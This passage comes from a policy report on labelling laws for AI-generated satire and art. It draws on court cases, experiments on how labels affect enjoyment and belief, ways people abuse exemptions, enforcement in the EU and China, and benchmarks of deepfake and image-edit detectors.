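The label would also have to apply to more than satire. Mendez criticised California's rule for singling out jokes, and compared it unfavourably with one that required labels on deceptive content in general. According to the California Attorney General, he had suggested in 2024 that a labelling requirement might be less restrictive than a ban. Hawaii's law covered deceptive election media in general and still lost in court, but its notice was about as intrusive as California's. Neither court had to decide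 whether a small icon on all realistic election deepfakes would be constitutional.

The answer could depend on which test an appeals court uses. Under exacting scrutiny, a short notice that informs voters without covering the picture would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. That test fits best when a campaign committee pays for the advertisement, because the notice then resembles the familiar statement of who paid for it. It is much less suited to a comedian with no connection to a campaign.

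#### Moving the label

A state could copy the EU's lighter label and let satirists put the notice beside the video or in its caption. This would interfere less with the joke, but it would not solve the problem that California used to justify its rule. Kohls had put "parody" in his title, but the word disappeared when Musk reposted the video. A notice at the end of the clip would stay with the file and leave the joke intact, but people who stopped watching early would miss it.

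Under strict scrutiny, a state has to show both that a required notice is effective and that it places only a small burden on the satirist. A notice inside the picture protects more viewers but burdens the satirist more. Moving it outside the picture makes the burden easier to defend, but the state then has a harder time showing that the notice is effective.

A machine-readable mark avoids much of this conflict because the satirist does not have to say anything. The rulings on satire did not consider such marks. A company might still argue that the government was compelling the company's own speech, but not that an invisible signal had undermined the satire.

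## Do labels spoil satire and art, and do lighter ones still inform people?

A lighter label for satire and art makes sense only if a prominent notice harms the work and a discreet one still informs people. Experiments give some support to both claims, but most tested stories, pictures or news posts rather than satire, and few compared a prominent label with a discreet one.

### Three messages a label can carry

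A label can mark content as AI-made, as false or as a joke, and none of these implies the others. A newspaper can illustrate a true report with an AI-made picture, a hoaxer can attach a false claim to a real photograph, and a comedian can write a fake announcement without using AI.

American election laws require differently worded AI disclaimers. LLRX's *Election misinformation & AI disclaimer wording* (2024) compares Michigan's disclaimer, which calls the content "manipulated" and refers to "speech or conduct that did not occur", with Florida's, which only discloses the use of generative AI. People reacted differently to the two, and LLRX suggests the wording as a possible reason. California's notice, which was struck down, conveyed both falsity and humour by describing content as manipulated for satire or parody.

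The difference matters to someone who receives the video of the finance minister's tax on laughter from a cousin:

| Message of the label | What the viewer learns | What the viewer could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI made this | The footage is artificial | The government may really be planning the tax, and AI only illustrates the news |
| This is false | The minister never announced the tax | Someone may be trying to deceive voters |
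| This is satire | Somebody is joking | The minister may have agreed to appear in the sketch |

Under the Code of Practice, the EU label is meant to indicate only the origin of content, not its trustworthiness. The free icon from Bontcheva and colleagues comes in three versions, with "generated", "modified" or the letters "AI" alone, and none of them indicates satire. A comedian who wants viewers to know that a video is a joke has to add that separately.

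### Does knowing about AI spoil a work?

The largest body of evidence concerns creative writing. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people rated creative or descriptive content. But the same researchers' later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to a summary by the business school Michigan Ross, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

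In the early experiments of the series, each participant read one short text by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT wrote it and others that a person did, then asked them to rate its quality and creativity and how much they enjoyed it. Both groups read the same texts, so the gap in their ratings came from what they believed about the author.

The paper's *Online Appendix* describes an experiment with 2,755 people in which disclosure lowered enjoyment but not ratings of creativity or quality. In another, with 2,753 people and prose from the newer GPT-4, disclosure lowered all three. In a third, it lowered creativity and enjoyment ratings less when the characters were aliens. Across the series, people seemed to rate AI writing lower because they found it less authentic, and humanising the AI or presenting the text as a collaboration did not reliably reduce this effect.

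In a newer and much smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on enjoyment, creativity, originality or willingness to recommend the story. With roughly 85 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 6% penalty for the AI label.

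Todasco and Cesare included a group that saw no author line. In the experiments described above, however, Raj and colleagues told the comparison group that a poet or an earlier participant had written the text. Part of the gap Raj and colleagues found may therefore be a bonus for human authorship, which an unlabeled work would not necessarily receive.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit pictures they like to human artists, whoever made them. It also cites evidence that people lower their ratings if they learn after a first impression that AI made the work. A film-maker who saves the disclosure for the end credits might therefore avoid distracting viewers but still disappoint them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research found similar penalties for visual art and poetry, even though people identified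 the real author at close to chance. None of these results concerns music.

All these studies measure the effect of learning that AI was used. A lighter label reveals the same fact as an ordinary one, so viewers who notice it will presumably lower their rating of the work by about as much. It can only reduce how much the label obscures the work, and none of the experiments on enjoyment put a notice across the work, so they don't show how much that matters.

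Article 50 forbids a disclosure that would "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The clause makes more sense as a limit on how intrusive the notice is than as a protection against disappointment at the use of AI. If a label could break the clause by disappointing people, the only label that complied might be one that nobody noticed, and that label would break the rule that disclosure must be clear.

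### Does a label kill the joke?

The judge in the California case thought a disclaimer would "kill the joke", but there is little research on AI satire itself. The most direct study, *I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024), reports two experiments with 2,808 people in the US. Participants watched deepfake parodies of politicians who took opposing positions on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer before the video.

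The disclaimer significantly affected how well viewers understood the parody and whether they recognised it as one. Understanding and recognition were linked to how much viewers enjoyed the video, discounted its message and mentally argued against it. A notice can therefore change how a joke comes across by changing what viewers think they are watching, which could in principle help the joke or harm it. Lu and Yuan's experiments are only indirect evidence about California's notice, because they tested a notice about AI shown before the video, while California's would have mentioned satire and stayed on the screen throughout.

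A satire label can also reduce how widely a post is shared. In Nieman Lab's *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019), the communication researchers Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen describe a comparison between two labels for inaccurate posts, a warning that fact-checkers had found the post inaccurate and a message that it came from a satirical site. The satire label was "uniquely effective". People were less likely to believe or share the stories, and they considered the source less credible. A satirist may not mind losing credibility as a news source, but one who depends on shares would lose part of the audience, even if the remaining viewers laughed just as much.

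#### Persuasion

A satirist who wants to change minds has less reason to worry about an AI label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about one of four policy areas, including geoengineering and salaries for college athletes. The researchers labelled the messages as AI-generated or as written by a human expert, or left them unlabelled. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points and the labels made no difference, although most participants believed them.

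Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* says the researchers chose issues that were neither widely discussed nor highly polarising. People may react differently to a label on a joke about a politician they already love or hate. The messages were also serious arguments, which can be sound whoever wrote them, while a deepfake works partly by seeming to show a real event.

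Even so, deepfakes seem to keep some influence on viewers who know they are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that the videos still affected people who had received a warning. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised that the videos were fake.

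These findings partly support California's expert, who told the court that deepfakes are "sticky". They also weaken the idea that a label destroys political satire, because a labelled video can still hurt its target. For the same reason, an AI icon is unlikely to undo the damage a malicious fake does to a politician.

### Do people notice and understand the label?

People need some kind of notice because they often fail to recognise AI video without one. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 participants judged 36 clips, half of them real. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips, 43% of the clips that AI had generated from a written description, and 79% of those it had animated from a still picture.

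Context does not always remind viewers that a video is AI-generated. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examined comments on Sora, OpenAI's platform for AI-generated video, where viewers had good reason to expect AI. One commenter wrote, "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real." Others asked why the videos carried no mark. The comments are not a representative survey, but they suggest that the venue or an opening notice may not be enough to keep people informed for a whole session.

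#### Wording

The EU tested designs for its icon with users in several member states. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people noticed all the designs well, but that versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The Code still allows the letters "AI" alone. If a satirist used that version and placed it beside the video, the label would be less clear and less prominent.

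The choice of words also affects what people think a label means. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A law that required either of the latter two labels on satire would therefore disclose the technique but also imply that the comedian meant to mislead people.

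*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes work by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels about how content was made with warnings about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the labels about AI origin hardly changed people's intention to engage with them. The warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. On that evidence, the EU's neutral wording should harm satirists less but also be less effective against hoaxes.

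#### Position

Position is the main difference between the EU's ordinary and lighter labels, but there is less evidence on it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Gamage and colleagues on ten label designs, which varied in sentiment, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. All ten led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, though trust in the label depended on the design. This is the best support for the idea that a modest label can work.

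Researchers ask participants in an experiment to look at a post that someone scrolling on a phone may see for only a second. A fair test of the lighter label would show people the same satirical video in a moving feed, with the icon on the picture for some and beside the frame for others, then ask whether they had noticed the icon. It would also need to vary the icon's size, since the Code lets deployers choose that too.

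### What people read into a label

Many people treat an origin label as evidence about truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people in the US and the EU, who judged whether the claims in social media posts were true. Some posts had real photographs and others had AI-made images, and each kind accompanied both true and false claims. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image, and a third saw some labels that were wrong or missing. The comparison with the first group gave four results:

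| Post | Effect of introducing labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | People judged it correctly more often |
| True claim, AI image | People believed it less |
| False claim, human-made image | People believed it more |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant difference |

The benefit was small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, because the mistakes outweighed the improvement. The difference was barely significant, but it is the opposite of what a policy meant to reduce misinformation is supposed to achieve.

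Participants still relied on the labels when some were wrong. They were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than the group that saw correct labels, because some of those images no longer had a label. Missing labels therefore make false claims harder to reject even when people know, or could know, that labels are unreliable.

The second row of the table matters for the newspaper that used AI to remove a passer-by and brighten the sky, because a label on its photograph could make readers doubt an accurate report. The experiment used wholly AI-made images, so a "modified" icon on a lightly edited photograph might do less harm. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study in which people distrusted headlines with an AI label because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. This risk of misplaced distrust is a good argument for keeping trivial edits outside the labelling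 duty.

Explaining why AI was used may help. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to an AI-made news image if the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than if it said it had done so to save money or gave only a simple disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a UK experiment with a label format chosen to match rules in the EU and China. The label reduced perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

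#### Content without a label

The third row of the table shows what psychologists call the implied truth effect. When some posts carry a warning, people find the remaining posts more credible because they assume that someone has checked them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that this effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

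If a law exempts realistic satire completely, as New York's does, a satirical video appears without a label among other AI videos that have one. Viewers who have learned to look for the label may take its absence as a sign that the video is real. A lighter label has the same problem if people miss it. The evidence for this effect is stronger for warnings that content is false than for labels that say how it was made, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked people about the claims in the posts, not about whether the images were authentic.

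Labels may also increase suspicion. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Labels make such a mixture obvious. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, warned the Code's drafters of a similar problem, citing research suggesting that labels make people think more about deepfakes, which makes them less willing to share good-quality news.

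The two effects are opposite, but both could occur at once. A careless viewer may trust anything without a label, while a wary one starts to doubt everything.

### How often do people take satire for fact?

The best figures come from before realistic AI video was common. In 2019, researchers surveyed a panel of Americans every two weeks for six months about widely shared political claims. The first survey had 1,204 participants, and later ones had 801 to 908. In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett analysed the answers on 120 falsehoods, 48 of them from satire. Some people believed the satirical claims, though fewer than believed falsehoods from other sources.

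Nieman Lab reports that, in the same project, eight of 23 false claims from The Babylon Bee were each called "definitely true" by at least 15% of Republicans. One of the most widely believed was based on invented quotations from the congresswoman Ilhan Omar. Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion, another satirical site, and almost one in eight was certain that a White House adviser had questioned the value of the rule of law.

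These figures come close to measuring context loss, because the researchers asked about each claim without its headline, website or author. They don't show how much the missing source contributed, because no group judged the same claims with the source attached. Some participants may never have seen the joke and guessed the claim was true because it sounded like something a politician they disliked would do. The satire label described above provides the closest evidence on the source's effect, because it restored that information and reduced belief.

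Poulsen and colleagues suggest several reasons people miss a joke. They may not know the events it refers to, or may not bother to work out why something seems odd. Some reinterpret satire of their own side as support for it, as many conservative viewers did with Stephen Colbert's parody of a conservative commentator. Real politics can also be strange enough to make an invented story plausible.

Format also matters, because written satire has fewer signals of humour than a television sketch, where the audience's laughter marks the punchline. An AI video can lack that laughter, as in the sober version of the tax-on-laughter video, where the minister stands in front of a flag and nobody laughs. Once someone reposts it without the account's name, viewers have few signals to distinguish it from a real press conference.

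An AI icon on the picture would still be visible after that repost and would show viewers that the footage is artificial. Some would conclude that the tax isn't real either. They would be right here, but the same habit would lead them to doubt a true announcement that a ministry had presented with an AI avatar. Adding the word "satire" next to the icon would show them why they shouldn't believe the claim about the tax.

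## How can the exceptions be abused?

The exceptions in disclosure laws depend on what a work is, who made it or who checked it, and people can misrepresent all of these. For example, the word "satire" next to an AI icon helps viewers only if the person who added it is honest. Some of the abuses below have already happened. Others are possible because of gaps in the wording but may not have happened yet, especially in the EU, where the rules have applied only since August 2026.

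### False claims about the work

#### Calling it a joke afterwards

In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer arrested after a protest in Minnesota. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, reports that the homeland security secretary's account had posted the original picture, and that the White House version showed her in tears. When asked whether the image was altered, the White House sent a post by one of its officials saying "The memes will continue", according to LBC's *White House posts digitally altered picture of woman arrested after ICE protest*. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Huamani that the reply was presumably an attempt to shield officials from criticism.

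The United States has no general federal labelling law, so the White House was not relying on a legal exception. But a complete exemption for satire, such as New York's, also lets people claim satire after the fact, because nobody has to claim the exemption in advance. Bruce Blakeman's campaign mentioned it only when a magazine asked. A late claim may still be true, and a judge would have to decide.

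A conditional exception closes this gap by requiring satirists to say that their work is satire when they publish it, but it also burdens honest satirists, which is partly why California's failed in court. The EU's exception depends on whether viewers could recognise the satire, so a later explanation doesn't help. Public authorities can be deployers under the AI Act, and a European government that posted a picture like the one of Levy Armstrong would very probably need the ordinary label, because people expect a realistic arrest photograph on an official account to be real.

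#### Deception dressed as parody

On 23 February 2026 a local Republican committee in Virginia posted an AI video of the state's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, promising never to encroach on the Constitution or take people's guns. The caption thanked the governor and included five exclamation marks. Thompson (2026), in *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video*, found that an AI tool had animated two portrait photographs from 2023.

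The committee's followers could probably tell that the thanks were sarcastic, but others could mistake the clip for one of Spanberger's own campaign videos. This ambiguity can benefit the person who posts a fake, because some viewers believe it and the poster can tell critics it was a joke. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who praised the White House's social media work, told Huamani that people who are "terminally online" recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents may not understand it and ask about it because it looks real.

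People who make AI videos could use a similar excuse by calling them fiction. After an immigration officer killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, AI videos spread that showed women driving away from officers and people throwing food at them. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told Huamani that most of these probably came from accounts trying to attract clicks, and that some opponents of the immigration agency might be watching them as "fan fiction". Huamani does not report that any of the makers have called them fiction.

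#### Advertisements with a plot

In the EU, an advertiser could put a simulated customer in a short comedy and ask for the lighter label, because the European Commission denies that label only to "exclusively" commercial content. The Commission's rule for mixed content doesn't prevent this, because it gives priority to a work's informative character and doesn't mention its commercial character.

This is only a possibility so far, and the advertiser would gain little, since the notice would move from the picture to beside it. Consumer law is a stronger safeguard, because a misleading advertisement is illegal whatever label it carries. Beijing's market regulator has also used advertising law against AI fakes, handling its first case of AI-forged celebrity images as false advertising, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

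### Losing or hiding the label

#### Reposting

A lighter label beside the frame is lost when someone saves and reposts the video, as the title of the fake Harris advertisement was. Even a label that survives may not stop a video's claims from spreading, because people can repeat them in their own words without the label. Shortly before Canada's 2025 election, a TikTok account published a deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney announcing controversial rules for cars. According to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025), the footage carried an AI label, fact-checkers debunked it and it was eventually taken down. It still received millions of views across several platforms, and influencers on TikTok went on repeating its claims.

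A label can also be hard to find on the original post. A candidate in Glasgow published campaign videos with the notice "illustrative AI scene" at the end of the caption. Full Fact's *Glasgow candidate’s ‘illustrative’ AI campaign videos don’t show real events* points out that many users would have had to click "see more" to see it. The candidate said the videos had always been meant to show goals, not past events, and moved the notice to the top after Full Fact got in touch. The EU's rules do not apply in Britain, but the Code of Practice would not allow a notice that people have to click to see, even for a creative work.

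The European Commission treats every new viewer as having their own "first exposure", so the label must reach later audiences too. It expects deployers with complex distribution chains to take proportionate measures, such as adding terms to their contracts with distributors. A film studio can do this with a streaming service, but a comedian has no contract with a stranger who reposts a clip.

#### Undeclared copies in China

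A user in China who obtains a copy without a visible label could post it without declaring the AI use, despite having promised to. The platform would then have to rely on the hidden mark or other traces of AI to identify it.

China punishes undeclared AI content on a large scale, but the published figures do not show how much of it began as an unlabelled copy. In February 2026 the internet regulator announced that a campaign had removed more than 543,000 items. TechNode (2026) lists fabricated stories, impersonations of public figures and invented incidents among the violations. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls this the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed since labelling became mandatory.

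### Dividing the work

#### A large change in small steps

Suppose the newspaper with the factory-fire photograph lightens the sky in several small edits until the smoke has gone. The EU's test for a machine-readable mark compares each output with its input, and each edit starts from the result of the last, so each may be minor on its own. The July guidelines do not specify whether providers must consider the edits together.

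The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues does not solve this problem. It requires providers who sign it to make their best efforts to keep existing metadata marks when someone uploads a marked file for editing, but a series of exempt edits leaves no mark to keep. It encourages providers to record the type of edit, such as the removal of an object, but does not require them to.

The newspaper still could not avoid the visible label this way. Whether a picture is a deepfake depends on how the finished picture appears, and the Commission's allowance for insignificant edits refers to changes to "pre-existing content", which most naturally means the original photograph. The newspaper would have to label the picture for the missing smoke however many steps the editing took. Without a mark in the file, though, outsiders would find it harder to discover that the picture needed a label. Nobody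 seems to have documented a case, but an investigator could settle one by comparing the published picture with the camera's file.

#### Review in name only

In another hypothetical case, a website that publishes 300 AI-written articles a day could name one editor as the reviewer of all of them. In an eight-hour day, the editor would have 96 seconds for each article, which is not enough to check the facts. This would not count as review in the EU, but a regulator might not have the records to prove it.

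#### Publishing through people the law does not bind

The AI Act's exclusion for private individuals would let a political party's supporters post realistic deepfakes without a label. The party could not tell them to do it, because the European Commission treats people who act on behalf of a professional deployer, or under its authority, as part of that deployer's activity. Hiring a freelancer would not avoid the labelling duty either. Supporters who make the videos unprompted, or after a vague hint, are much harder to deal with. The party could then share their videos without becoming a deployer, because it did not decide how to use the AI system. Other laws or professional rules might still require a label.

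The gap is wider in South Korea, because businesses that make content with another company's AI tool also count only as users. This allows advertisements like the ones with invented experts and faked celebrities that prompted the government's labelling plans.

China's rules do cover private individuals. In August 2025, a month before the rules took effect, Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, jokingly posted an unlabelled AI video of his "new Maybach". Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that old friends called to ask for loans. His real vehicle was a van worth less than a tenth as much. Chinese law now requires people to declare that such videos are AI-generated. In the EU, Wang would not have to label the video unless he posted it as part of his business, for example to advertise the guesthouse.

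### How strong are the safeguards?

Some of the safeguards rely on records that a regulator can check, while others depend on how the regulator reads a work:

| Safeguard | What a regulator could verify | What requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU: the work must "evidently" be satire, art or fiction | Where it appeared, with what caption, and what the account usually posts | Whether viewers would have recognised it |
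| EU: a work's informative character prevails | Whether it contains real facts or imitates a news format | Whether it "informs" or only comments |
| EU: AI changes after sign-off end the exception for reviewed text | When the editor approved the text, and what changed afterwards | Whether the change was substantive |
| China: logs of unlabelled copies | Who received a copy, and whether the post declares AI use | Very little |
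| China: ban on tampering with labels | Whether a label or mark is missing | Whether someone removed it maliciously |
| Code of Practice: keeping labels along the distribution chain | Whether a signatory asked its distributors to keep them | Whether its efforts were good enough |

#### The "evidently" test

The "evidently" test protects well against claims of satire made after the fact, because a regulator can judge the post as viewers saw it and does not have to prove that the maker is lying. The maker's intention matters only in setting a fine, where the European Commission lists negligence and intent among the factors.

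The test is less predictable for ambiguous work. Two regulators could agree on every fact about the sober video of the finance minister's tax on laughter and still disagree about whether the joke was evident. Requiring the ordinary label in doubtful cases makes the exceptions harder to abuse, but it also means deadpan comedians must use that label more often.

#### The priority for informative character

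The rule that informative character takes priority should stop a publisher from adding a few jokes to a fake news bulletin and calling it creative. But a regulator that applied the rule literally would also deny the exception to comedians who parody the news.

#### Changes after sign-off

The rule on AI changes after sign-off is easier to enforce, at least where a newsroom's publishing system keeps earlier versions. An inspector could compare the text the editor approved with the published text, and would need judgement only for small rewrites. But the rule does not cover a sham review before sign-off.

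A regulator could investigate a sham review by comparing the number of articles with the number of reviewers. Signatories to the Code that are not regulated media companies must describe the staff they assign to review, so the website with 300 articles a day would have to record that it has only one editor if it had signed. The Commission says publishers that have not signed can expect more detailed requests for information. In an eight-hour day, that editor would have 96 seconds per article, which would be hard to defend, though even a plausible ratio would not prove that anyone read the articles.

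#### China's logs and ban on tampering

China's logs are the most factual safeguard in the table. An investigator who finds an undeclared post may be able to use its hidden mark to trace it to the person who requested the copy. This works only if the mark is still in the file and the provider still has the log. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires providers to keep these logs for only six months. The logs record who received a copy but not where that person published it.

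The ban on tampering applies only to malicious acts, so someone whose software dropped the metadata by accident has not broken it.

The authorities also put pressure on the companies. In April 2026 they punished three platforms over labelling, along with the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

#### Labels along the distribution chain

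The Code's encouragement to keep labels on content as it is distributed is the weakest of these safeguards, because signatories can ignore it without breaking the Code. It covers both lighter and ordinary labels, but it does not bind other people who repost a clip. Providers who sign must generally prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata marks, though the Code acknowledges that they cannot guarantee compliance. Signatories who release open-source systems need only advise against removal.

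The Code's rules on detection are more useful because they require signatories to give regulators, media organisations and fact-checkers free and unlimited access to their detection tools. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a digitally signed, timestamped result, which could serve as evidence. The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google watermarking system initially flagged the Levy Armstrong photograph. Calling a picture a meme does not change what is in the file, but a detection tool can show only that AI was involved, and a satirist's video would produce the same result as a hoaxer's.

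The Digital Services Act covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. Very large platforms must reduce the systemic risks they create, and one measure the law suggests is prominently labeling realistic fakes, regardless of who made them or with what tool. Those labels could cover a private individual's deepfake or a reposted clip, but platforms may choose other measures instead.

### When the safeguards hit real satirists

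Someone willing to falsely call their content satire is probably also willing to leave off the label, so stricter rules place the greatest burden on people who try to follow them.

The harm done by reading the exception strictly depends on what happens to a satirist who loses it. In the EU, a comedian whose joke is not evident enough may still publish the video, but has to put the icon on the picture instead of beside it. That burden is tolerable because a strict reading makes false claims of satire harder. In Minnesota, the same misjudgement before an election could be a crime, so a strict reading would do much more harm there.

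#### Complaints

The politician in a video and that politician's supporters can complain about breaches of Article 50. An organised group could file dozens of complaints against a satire account. The authority might reject them all, but it could first ask the comedian to explain how each video was labelled and why. A broadcaster has lawyers to handle this, but a comedian who works alone may find it easier to stop making jokes about that politician. This kind of abuse is hypothetical in Europe so far, but California's law, which was struck down, let anyone who had seen a video sue over it.

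Some rules limit unfounded complaints. Signatories to the Code must correct missing or wrong labels that other people report, but only if the report is substantiated. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. That rule does not cover complaints to the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Those authorities could protect satirists by first checking public facts, such as the account's history and the label on the post, and contacting them only if real doubt remained.

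#### Labels the maker did not choose

In China, a platform can label a satirist's work as AI-generated even if the satirist didn't use AI. The social network Rednote said in February 2026 that it would label content it detected as AI-generated if creators did not declare it, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, so a comedian who plays a minister in a wig and make-up could be wrongly labelled and lose credit for the performance. The comedian could also lose viewers, because Rednote shows undeclared AI content to fewer people. China's 2025 labelling measures forbid people to harm others through improper labelling, which might cover a rival who puts a false AI label on someone's work, but they give the comedian no way to appeal against a platform's honest mistake.

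Enforcement campaigns add to the risk. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that the regulator had removed more than 520,000 short videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts since January in a campaign to standardise labels. The totals do not show how many of the videos were jokes or how many decisions were wrong.

The campaign against AI misuse that began in April also targeted "digital swill", low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Absurd comedy often has muddled logic on purpose, and a correct label would not protect it, as with parodies of the classics.

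## Can AI models judge when a label is owed?

AI models can help with parts of this decision, but no published test appears to cover all of it. The best models can explain what a satirical article makes fun of, yet they often miss a small edit to a photograph. The legal answer also depends on facts outside the content, such as where a video appears or whether an editor checked a text.

Under the EU's rules, the decision breaks down into six questions:

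| Question | What the content can show | What else the answer may need |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | Marks in the file, or traces in the picture, sound or text | Production records, if the marks are gone |
| How far did AI change the meaning? | Only the finished version | The original, and the facts it recorded |
| Does the result resemble something real? | Most of the answer, if the person or place is well known | Knowledge of less famous people and places |
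| Would this audience be misled? | How realistic it looks | Where it appears, and what people there expect |
| Is it evidently satire or art? | Exaggeration, style, words on the screen | The account, the venue and the events it refers to |
| Did a person review it? | Nothing | The publisher's records |

A model given only the file of the finance minister announcing a tax on laughter can look for signs of AI and may recognise the minister, but the file does not show that a satire account posted it. For the news photograph, the model would need the original to find out that a passer-by is missing, and the article to judge whether that matters.

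### Was AI used?

If a file still has its machine-readable mark, software can read the mark without analyzing the content. If the mark is gone, a detector has to look for traces of AI in the content itself, and this often fails on material that circulates online.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that people had shared online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 tools on them:

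| Kind of tool | AI images caught, on average | Real photographs wrongly flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| 6 specialist models that combine image analysis with language | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| 8 general-purpose models | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Best overall: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The models received only the image and ran with extended reasoning off or low, so a newer model that can search the web might do better. Still, the results show that older tests are a poor guide to real use. One visual detector averaged 95% on eight earlier image collections but scored 60.6% on this one, where guessing would score 50%.

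Yu and colleagues removed any surrounding post before calculating the averages in the table. Losing that context affects general-purpose models as well as people. The researchers had 126 of the AI images both in the full post and cropped to the picture, and cropping lowered the general-purpose models' detection rate by 12.8 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rejected a picture of a train because it carried a watermark from the video generator Sora, then accepted the cropped picture as plausible news footage. On 12 posts, cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, and the detection rate fell by about 45 points.

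Information about events can also help a model spot fakes. The Chinese model Kimi K3 rejected a fake picture of the Hollywood sign during a wildfire, partly because the sign had survived the fire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the picture because the light and terrain looked right. Similar information might expose the minister's video, since no such tax exists. But a model without access to current news cannot check what a minister announced an hour ago.

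#### Political video

Detectors have similar trouble with AI video of politicians. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tests published detectors that other researchers had trained on general video. Its test set has 10,800 AI-generated clips of invented politicians in scenes such as speeches and press briefings, and 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House and the US Senate.

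AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The published detectors had AUCs between 0.448 and 0.781. Based on their makers' training data, the detectors were expected to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, but they flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political footage.

A new detector by Cakiroglu and colleagues reached 0.941 but still flagged about 8% of the real clips. A real tax announcement looks like sober footage of an official at a lectern, so a platform that relied on such a detector would sometimes put an AI label on a genuine announcement.

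### How far did AI change the meaning?

The news photograph is harder to judge than the minister's video because nearly all of it is real. Yu and colleagues obtained the original photographs for 20 AI-edited images and tested tools on each pair. A tool passed only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most tools accepted both pictures.

One pair closely resembles the factory-fire example. According to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, someone submitted a photograph of a shopfront, edited to remove two parked vehicles, as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 tools correctly told the original and the edited version apart.

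Edits that look normal are generally the hardest to find. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI editors to make two versions of each of 6,500 photographs, replacing the same object with something plausible in one and something odd in the other. A chair at a dining table might become another chair or a traffic barrier. They then tested how well nine public tools could mark the edited area.

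Each tool's score measured the overlap between the area it marked and the area that had changed, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The tools did worse on the plausible edits in 26 of 27 comparisons, and the best average score on those edits was 0.273. Another AI tool had estimated which areas had changed, and those estimates may contain errors. The edits replaced objects rather than removing them, so the scores do not apply directly to a photo with a passer-by erased.

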